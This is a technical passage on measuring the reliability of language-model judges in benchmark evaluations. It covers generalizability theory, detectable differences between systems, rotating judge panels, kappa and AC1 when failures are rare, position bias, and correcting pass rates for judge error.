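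Judges may also not be fully independent of one another. In a test with five open-weight models, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between judges from different model families as between judges from the same family. Six judges from one company therefore provide less independent evidence than six from different companies.

### Separating the sources of error

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method from educational testing for studies with several sources of error. A pupil's mark depends partly on the pupil, but also on which questions were in the exam and who marked it. In a *G-study*, several examiners mark every answer, and researchers estimate the variance component for each source of variation. A *D-study* then uses those components to predict how reliable the exam would be with more questions or more examiners. *Exploring LLM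 Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the method to compare human and language-model raters on an exam in Chinese.

Anand puts AI systems in the pupils' place. Each system answers a set of items, and each judge scores every answer several times. When an evaluator compares systems on the same items with the same judges, hard items and harsh judges affect all systems alike and cancel out. The error variance that remains is

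σ_δ² = σ_si² ÷ n_i + σ_sj² ÷ n_j + σ_sij² ÷ (n_i × n_j) + σ_e² ÷ (n_i × n_j × n_r),

where n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge scores an answer. The table shows each term for MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part conversational questions, with one judge scoring each answer once on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand reports the system-by-item and three-way components, and the other two follow approximately from the published reliability figures.

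| Component | What it captures | Size | Error with 30 items | Error with 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System by item, σ_si² | Some systems do unusually well or badly on particular items | 0.286 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 |
| System by judge, σ_sj² | Some judges favour particular systems | 0.029 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| System by item by judge, σ_sij² | A judge favours a system on particular items | 0.267 | 0.0089 | 0.0001 |
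| Repeat scoring, σ_e² | A judge gives the same answer a different score | 0.10 | 0.0033 | less than 0.0001 |
| Total, σ_δ² | | | 0.051 | 0.030 |

Reliability has the same form as the ICC, with systems in place of people:

reliability = σ_s² ÷ (σ_s² + σ_δ²).

The variance between systems, σ_s², was 0.044 on MT-Bench. With 30 items, the reliability is 0.044 ÷ (0.044 + 0.051), or about 0.46. With 3,000 items it rises to about 0.60, and there it stops. Every term except system-by-judge has the number of items in its denominator, so as the number of items grows, those terms shrink towards zero. With one judge, what remains is

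maximum reliability = σ_s² ÷ (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

Like bias in an assay, a judge's preference for one system's style does not average out, however many answers the judge scores.

Collecting more items can even be misleading if the margin of error ignores variation between judges. Messing tested ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals on human-preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Each interval used only one judge and one prompt to estimate the average result across three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78 per cent of the intervals contained that average, fewer than with 100 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result for its own judge and prompt.

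### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

Anand estimated these components from 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The questions came from three benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had selected to separate strong systems from weak ones.

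The smallest detectable difference between two systems is 2.77 × σ_δ, which uses the same multiplier as the repeatability limit. For one judge scoring each answer once, it ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across the four sets at their usual numbers of items. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers whose scales could be converted to the same range. The median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than the smallest detectable difference for any of the four sets.

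The 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench itself allow the closest comparison. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the 0.54-point limit for its 80 questions. Of all 60 improvements, 60 to 73 per cent fell below the limits for the public benchmarks, depending on which limit Anand applied. Anand treats that range as an upper bound because most of the papers used benchmarks that the study had not measured.

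Improvements below the limit may still be real but too small to distinguish from error. The formula treats the two systems as independent, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge's bias toward one version's style may apply equally to the other, which would make the comparison more precise than the formula implies.

The choice of judges matters a great deal. The nine included an old model, a deliberately weak one and the duplicate served by another provider. Anand therefore treats the other six, all current models when the study ran, as the main panel:

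| Item set | Maximum reliability with one judge, nine-judge panel | Same, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge panel | Same, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three scores per answer. A conventional threshold for good reliability is 0.8. A single judge could not reach it on any of the sets with the nine-judge panel, but can on three of them with the current judges. MT-Bench is almost exactly at the threshold, at 0.798, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't show whether it still falls short, as Anand says it does. The algebra implies that there is a maximum, but its height depends on the judges and systems in the study.

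Agreement also depends on the rubric. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and eight judges, the maximum rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Changing the rubric required no extra requests, so it is worth trying before paying for a larger panel.

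All these figures have several limits. The six current judges came from only two companies. The Arena-Hard results rest on 17 items, and about 15 per cent of the systems' answers were cut off at the length limit. The systems also ranged from 2024 models to much stronger ones, which raises the reliability figures. Among ten leading models, differences between systems made up only 2.8 per cent of the score variance on MT-Bench, compared with 4.5 per cent in the full set.

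Human raters would not necessarily do better. On an older set of news summaries scored by both humans and models, Anand found that the ratio of system-by-rater variance to real variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models and 0.34 for human experts. High reliability did not guarantee the right ranking. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but in every design the judges picked out the experts' top three systems only slightly more often than chance.

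### Comparing answers in pairs

In many benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand tested this method by comparing 12 systems with a fixed opponent, gpt-4o-mini, on 24 items. Four judges made each comparison twice in each order of the two answers. After removing incomplete data, Anand found a maximum single-judge reliability of 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The judges agreed far more on which answer was better than on how many points an answer deserved.

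However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so showing the new system first every time could produce a larger apparent gain than most papers report. Evaluators can largely remove this bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

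Even with both orders, 70 per cent of the published improvements were below the smallest difference one judge could detect, which was about 10 points at the benchmarks' usual sizes. The published variance components suggest that this is due mainly to the judges, although Anand attributes it to the number of items. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited items one judge could not detect a difference smaller than 2.77 × √0.0011, or about 9 points. Reliability could still be as high as 0.986 because the 12 systems' win rates ranged from 10 to 87 per cent.

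Readers of published papers often can't tell how serious these problems are. Anand found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 and coded a sample of about half of them. In that sample, 227 papers used a judge to compare systems. Of these, 91 per cent named the judge, but only 39 per cent specified its version and only 46 per cent reported any measure of uncertainty. Only 16 per cent controlled the order of answers, though order matters only when a judge sees more than one. A language model extracted this information. In a check of 30 papers, 88 per cent of its entries matched a human's, but they matched much less often on whether a paper had specified the judge's version. The heading of Anand's results table also gives the sample as 92 papers instead of 227.

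### Rotating the judges

When one judge isn't enough, several can score every answer, but this multiplies the cost. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose giving each answer to one judge and rotating through the panel. They tested five models on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, with the same five models as judges. Each model answered every MT-Bench question ten times and went through every MindEval scenario five times. These repeats let them estimate the variation in a model's own answers separately. Anand's main design mixes this variation with the system-by-item term because the judges rescored the same answer.

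The variance components for a single score ranged as follows across the five models:

| Source | MT-Bench, scale 1 to 10 | MindEval, scale 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question or scenario | 0.39 to 1.53 | 0.005 to 0.034 |
| The model's own variation between answers | 0 to 0.27 | 0.002 to 0.10 |
| Judge | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Everything else, including interactions | 0.56 to 1.49 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

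On MT-Bench, with one judge and one answer per question, the judge accounts for more than 94 per cent of the variance in a model's benchmark score. The judge is not the largest source of variance in a single score, but the benchmark score is an average over 80 questions, and averaging divides every other variance component by 80 while leaving the judge's unchanged.

That percentage overstates the difficulty of ranking models because it includes differences in the judges' general harshness, which cancel out when models are compared. Based on the paper's average scores, these differences seem to account for about three fifths of the judge variance on MT-Bench. The rest is disagreement about the models, and it is enough to change the winner. Three of the judges ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, while the Llama judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.2 ranked itself first.

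An evaluator who can make five judge calls per question could use them in four ways. In the formulas, σ_β² is the variance between a model's answers, σ_γ² is the judge variance, σ_ε² is the remaining variance and n is the number of questions. The formulas leave out the variance between questions, which is the same for all four methods. The standard deviations are for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model with the largest variance components, on MT-Bench.

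| Method | Error variance | Standard deviation, in points | How often the top model differed from the full panel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores all five answers to every question | σ_γ² + (σ_β² + σ_ε²) ÷ 5n | 0.98 | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²) ÷ 5n | 0.082 | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | (5σ_β² + σ_ε²) ÷ 5n | 0.084 | 27% |
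| Each judge scores one of five answers | (σ_β² + σ_ε²) ÷ 5n | 0.066 | 20% |

Rotation gives the best result because every judge contributes equally, so their harshness and leniency average out to the panel's mean, and no calls go to scoring the same answer twice. Most of the benefit comes from using several judges, since even choosing them at random removes over nine tenths of the standard deviation. Even with 50 calls per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the panel about half the time. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart on the panel's average, which explains why even rotation often picked the wrong winner at five calls. On MindEval, where the models were further apart, a single judge picked a different winner 20 per cent of the time, and all three methods with several judges matched the panel every time.

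The method can also work with only one call per question. The evaluator shuffles the questions and gives them to the judges in turn, which costs the same as using a single judge. Without shuffling, one judge might get all the mathematics questions and another all the creative writing. Rotation recovers only the panel's average opinion, including any bias its members share. Zhu and colleagues had only five judges, including a small, older model that tied for first place when it did the scoring but came last when the panel did.

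### How much judges differ elsewhere

Dalerci and colleagues compared how much scores vary between judges with how much they vary when one judge repeats its scoring. They had GPT-4o Mini score sets of 200 model outputs ten times each, then had three judges from different companies score sets of the same size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation for one output was 0.043 to 0.054 between repeats and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the quality measured. The variation between judges was therefore two to four times the variation between repeats. They call this a ratio of variances, but it is a ratio of standard deviations, and the ratio of variances is about 5 to 17.

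Some of the disagreement arose because the judges applied different standards when scoring whether an answer was faithful to its source. GPT-4o Mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest faithfulness score of the three judges for 90 per cent of the outputs. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, so adjusting for harshness would not have removed all the disagreement. These figures are for single outputs scored by three fairly old models. Some of the disagreement would average out over a whole benchmark, but the study did not measure how much would remain.

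Newer judges can agree much better on simple tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges with every combination of three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were, and their average scores differed from human ratings by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In another task, the judges compared answers to difficult questions with the correct answers and were right 96.5 per cent of the time. The choice of judge still mattered more than the prompt or scale overall, and averaging three different judges reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent. Toxicity, which is more subjective, produced more disagreement than positivity.

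In medicine, the choice of judge can change the conclusion of a study. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) used several language models to look for errors and bias in answers to simulated patients. Some results were statistically significant with one judge but differed substantially with another. The significance test accounted for the number of patients but not for the choice of judge.

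### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models and can afford 120 judge calls for each. A pilot has given the MT-Bench components in the table above. With 30 items and four judges who each score every answer once, the error variance is

0.286 ÷ 30 + 0.029 ÷ 4 + (0.267 + 0.10) ÷ 120 = 0.020,

and the smallest detectable difference is 2.77 × √0.020, or 0.39 points. The other ways of spending 120 calls compare as follows:

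| Items | Judges | Who scores each answer | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | The same judge, four times | 0.61 points |
| 120 | 1 | The same judge, once | 0.52 |
| 12 | 10 | All ten judges | 0.48 |
| 60 | 2 | Both judges | 0.42 |
| 30 | 4 | All four judges | 0.39 |
| 120 | 4 | One judge, in rotation | 0.31 |
| 120 | 8 | One judge, in rotation | 0.26 |

Repeating the same judge is the worst choice because it reduces only the repeat-scoring term, which was already small. With 120 calls, using ten judges leaves too few items. If every judge scores every answer, the best split for this budget is 30 items and four judges, as Anand also found. The best split is 60 items and six judges with 360 calls, and 108 items and ten judges with 1,080. A single score per answer was best at every budget.

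Rotation does better still because it combines many items with many judges. The same judge must score both models on a given item for the comparison to be fair. Rotation also needs 120 items, more than MT-Bench has, and 120 answers from each model instead of 30. If new items are expensive, as they are for discharge summaries, the evaluator would do better with 30 items and four judges. If the evaluator cares only about one particular judge's verdict, the system-by-judge term no longer counts as error, and 120 items with that judge would be better.

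The best split also depends on the benchmark. On a safety benchmark where judges decided whether answers were acceptable, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score and the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and scoring everything eight times would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Its items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on new questions first and then on new prompts.

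Messing recommends a small pilot with a broad set of plausible judges, varying only the conditions that will vary in use. The pilot needs a crossed design, and it needs duplicate scores to separate random variation in a judge's scores from its consistent scoring patterns.

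## Checking whether raters agree

Many evaluations produce a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, instead of a score. To validate a judge, evaluators often have it and an expert mark the same answers, then calculate the percentage of verdicts that match. When nearly every answer is acceptable, this percentage can be high even if the judge and the expert never flag the same answer as bad.

### Agreement beyond chance

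Suppose a doctor and a judge each mark the same 100 discharge summaries as pass or fail. They both pass the same 90. The doctor fails five that the judge passes, and the judge fails five others that the doctor passes. They agree on 90 per cent of the summaries, but they never fail the same one.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement to expect if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated:

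κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for agreement below chance. Each rater passes 95 per cent of the summaries. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a summary 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05.

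The table compares this case with two others that have the same ten disagreements. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) analysed the first two cases, among others, in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

| | No shared failures | Five shared failures | Half pass, half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 85 | 45 |
| Only the doctor passes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
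| Both fail | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on failures | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If almost all the summaries pass, two raters could agree about 90 per cent of the time without reading any of them, so 90 per cent agreement is no evidence that they notice the same faults. It is strong evidence if half the summaries fail, because raters who didn't read them would then agree only half the time.

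Safety tests usually resemble the first two columns, because developers train models to avoid unsafe answers. Kappa then depends on very few cases. If five answers that both raters passed were instead failed by both, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.44. Testers can get a more stable kappa by adding answers they suspect are unsafe, but it then measures agreement on the enriched sample, not on answers from ordinary use.

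Real studies produce almost exactly these numbers. Two raters each approved 95.0 per cent of the question-and-answer pairs in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, and agreed on 90.4 per cent. Kappa was −0.011, and the researchers do not claim high agreement beyond chance.

Kappa is also zero whenever one rater passes everything and the other does not, because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the other rater's pass rate. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of zero for a criterion on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. That zero is presumably a placeholder, because with perfect agreement the formula gives 1, or 0 ÷ 0 if both raters gave every model the same label.

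### What to report when failures are rare

The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts, from which readers can calculate any statistic they want. Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe a proposal from 1990 to report agreement separately for each category. For failures, this is

2 × joint failures ÷ (the doctor's failures + the judge's failures).

It is 0 ÷ 10 in the first column and 10 ÷ 20 in the second. This is probably the most useful single number for a safety test, because it shows whether the raters flag the same answers as unsafe.

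Another common remedy is Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but replaces p_e with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the first column this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives an AC1 of (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or 0.89. The statistician Kilem Gwet derived the formula by assuming that raters are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest. If most summaries are obviously fine, two raters who pass them agree because they judged them correctly, and a correction for chance should not discount that agreement.

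In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that 2π(1 − π) is the *disagreement* to expect from two unrelated raters with the same pass rate. As passes become more common, raters are more likely to match by luck, but AC1 rises. In their example, two raters each pass 90 per cent of items and never fail the same one. That is the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates, yet AC1 is 0.76. Agreement in the first column of the table is also the lowest possible, since two raters with five failures each can disagree on at most ten summaries. Raters who passed 95 per cent of summaries at random would typically have an AC1 of about 0.90.

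Shankar and Bangdiwala see AC1's closeness to the observed agreement as an advantage. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that others have found AC1 to vary less from sample to sample than kappa. It also points out that chance agreement can't be observed. It has to be estimated from a model of how raters would behave without real agreement, and AC1 and kappa use different models. For safety testing, the objection to AC1 seems stronger, because AC1 falls slightly between the first column and the second even though the raters go from agreeing on no failures to agreeing on half of them.

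### Choosing a statistic

The right statistic also depends on the kind of rating and the number of raters. The table mostly follows *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language technology.

| Ratings | Raters | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Categories without an order, such as types of error | Two | Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good | Two | Weighted kappa |
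| Categories without an order | Three or more, with the same number of ratings for every item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any of these, or numerical scores, with some ratings missing | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | ICC |

*Weighted kappa* counts small disagreements less than large ones. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. In the geospatial study, raters scored how easily people could access and deploy each model, and they disagreed only over whether some models belonged at level 2 or level 3. The quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted kappa.

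Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over every pair of raters. The average can hide one category on which they hardly agree, so *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking each category's contribution.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. When two raters use unordered categories and no ratings are missing, alpha is roughly equal to Cohen's kappa, though James describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the raters' labels to calculate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own pass rate. The difference matters if one rater is much stricter. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the raters pass 60 and 30 of 100 items and agree on 60. Kappa is 0.26, while alpha would be about 0.19. When the raters pass 60 and 70 items and again agree on 60, kappa is only 0.13. A judge that is far stricter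 than the experts can therefore get a higher kappa than one that passes about as many answers as they do.

The ICC has several forms. Suppose one judge gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The *consistency* form ignores this constant gap and equals 1, while the *absolute agreement* form counts it as error and equals 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking models, but a hospital that accepts only summaries scoring at least 4 needs absolute agreement. Each form also has one version for single scores and another for averaged scores, which gives a higher value, so readers need to know which form and version a paper reports.

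Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The labels don't take into account how common failures are or how serious a mistake would be. They also don't carry over to other statistics, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns in the case of AC1. The doctor and the judge with no shared failures would have "poor" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

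### Agreement with itself and with other judges

Evaluators can use any of these statistics to compare a judge with itself, with other judges or with experts. A judge's agreement with itself is its repeatability, and its agreement with other judges shows how much the choice of judge matters. Neither kind of agreement shows that the verdicts are right, so evaluators also need the comparison with experts.

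*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, agree with themselves, using 29 questions with two answers each. The judges compared each pair of answers 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Both models date from 2024 and 2025, respectively, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

On average, 13.6 per cent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, while on 28 per cent more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan's estimate that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run is too low. If a judge picks one answer 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. Some of the changes may not be random either, because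 the order of the two answers varied between trials and judges often favour the answer in a particular position. At temperature 0, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell to 2.8 per cent for one judge and 7.9 per cent for the other.

The ICC for the scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which Yagubyan calls poor to moderate reliability. But the answers were all good, with average scores above 9, and even a precise judge gets a low ICC when the answers vary so little in quality. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points.

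The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51. More votes would not have raised the agreement between judges much. A majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 about 95 per cent of the time, but that only shows what a particular judge tends to prefer.

#### Small changes to the prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges stay consistent when the prompt contains typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They borrowed a model from exam design, in which the probability that a judge gives an answer a score of at least k is

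1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here θ is the answer's underlying quality, β_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between answers near that point. The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so θ represents quality by that judge's standards.

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for judges. At least 70 per cent of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences in quality, not uncertainty in the estimates. The spread of quality among answers with the same score also had to vary little between versions of the prompt, with a coefficient of variation of at most 0.10. None of the seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries but failed on coherence.

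The second requirement can miss a uniform shift in scores. If a reworded prompt raised every score by one point, the same answers would still be grouped together, and the measure would not change. Evaluators also need to compare the average scores.

Some of the unreliability came from the rating scale. When judges rated how natural a conversation sounded on a three-point scale, between 57 and 87 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences in naturalness. With a five-point scale, this rose to between 91 and 95 per cent. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve on that.

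#### Replacing the judge

Evaluators also replace judges when new models come out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of answers that people had already judged. Only two of the 18 comparisons between one model and the next showed a clear improvement, both when the second-smallest Qwen3 model replaced the smallest. No judge was best on all four sets. Evaluators therefore need to rescore some old answers with the new judge before comparing its results with the old judge's.

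Yang and colleagues also tested whether repeated votes make a judge more accurate. If a judge were right 80 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five votes would be right 94 per cent of the time. But a judge tends to make the same mistake about the same answer each time. On one of the sets, LLMBar, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Panels that combined different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

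### Consistent and wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. For 16 of the judges, they measured how consistent the verdicts were over three to five runs. They also showed these judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how often one position won. Without position bias, each position should win half the time.

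The most consistent judge was Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts. But answers in one position won about 69 per cent of its comparisons. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and answers in one position won about 63 per cent of its comparisons. Consistency does not cause bias, and several judges had very little of it. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost evenly balanced between positions and had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.875.

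Choi and colleagues found a similar problem with judges of images. By their measure, between 80 and 96 per cent of the variation in the judges' estimates of quality was real, but those estimates had a correlation close to zero with human scores. The judges were apparently measuring something stable other than what people meant by quality.

One of Norman and colleagues' main results is that all 21 judges matched the human verdict on MT-Bench about 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but their kappas were 34 to 41 percentage points lower. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since the possible verdicts are "A", "B" and "tie". But with that level of chance agreement, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. The discrepancy probably arises because the percentage leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while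 kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from how judges handle ties.

The choice of benchmark also affects which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Agreement with human labels can also be misleading. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges that were blind to the quality they were supposed to assess reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets.

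### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Evaluators can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for this purpose in 1978.

The calculation needs two error rates. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge's pass rate will on average be

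pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 per cent. Of 1,000 answers, about 833 are correct, and the judge passes 750 of them. It also wrongly passes 50 of the 167 incorrect answers, which makes 800 passes.

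The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly when 75 per cent of answers are correct. If the judge passes 40 per cent of a weaker model's answers, the same formula gives a corrected rate of 17 per cent. The judge therefore understates the gap between the two models, at 40 points instead of 67.

#### The cost of calibration

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that experts have also marked. If the judge marks n answers, and the calibration sample has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

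[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed pass rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The first term comes from the test answers and the other two from the calibration sample. Dividing by (q₀ + q₁ − 1)², which is 0.36 in the example, nearly triples the variance.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
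| Judge's pass rate on 1,000 answers, uncorrected | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 83% | ±4.1 |
| Corrected, with error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers | 83% | ±9.5 |
| Experts mark 200 random answers, without a judge | 83% | ±5.2 |

The uncorrected result has the narrowest margin, but its range of 77.5 to 82.5 per cent leaves out the true value. Having the judge mark more answers helps little, because the corrected margin would still be ±8.5 points with an unlimited number. Splitting the calibration sample into about 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers, following Lee and colleagues' rule, would reduce the corrected margin from ±9.5 to about ±8.7 points.

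In this example, the hospital would do better to drop the judge and have experts mark 200 answers directly. Lee and colleagues' condition implies that a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat experts who mark the same number of answers only if both exceed about 85 per cent. The threshold rises to about 90 per cent when 83 per cent of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task. However, one calibration sample can serve for several models, which reduces the expert marking needed for each.

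When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a judge catches nine of them but also flags 2 per cent of the safe ones. The judge flags about 29 answers in total, nearly three times the number that are unsafe. If the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, the formula recovers the true rate of 1 per cent. But if the tester estimates from the calibration sample that the judge flags 3 per cent of safe answers instead of 2, the corrected rate falls below zero.

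Reusing a calibration sample also requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. The share of correct answers may change, and Lee and colleagues show that their method handles this better than several alternatives. But a stronger model may make subtler mistakes, which the judge misses more often. The judge's specificity would then be lower than in the calibration sample, and the corrected rate would be too high. The correction applies only to the overall rate and doesn't show which of the 800 passes were wrong.

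### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree and have no rule for settling their differences, contrary to what Lee and colleagues assume. In one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, 200 answers to technical questions, the kappa was 0.562 for human raters and 0.620 for the best judge against the same people. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it was 0.920 for humans and 0.753 for the best judge. A kappa of 0.62 may therefore be close to the best achievable on one task and well below it on another, which is a further reason to distrust the verbal labels.

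Experts can disagree because one of them made a slip or because the instructions were unclear, like the request to "show temporary medication" in the study by Deschepper and colleagues. Evaluators should treat this kind of disagreement as error and reduce it. But experts may also understand the question the same way and still weigh the answer differently. One doctor may fail a discharge summary for leaving out a minor side effect, while another passes it because a shorter summary is easier to use. James points out that averaging away such differences loses information, because they are not merely noise.

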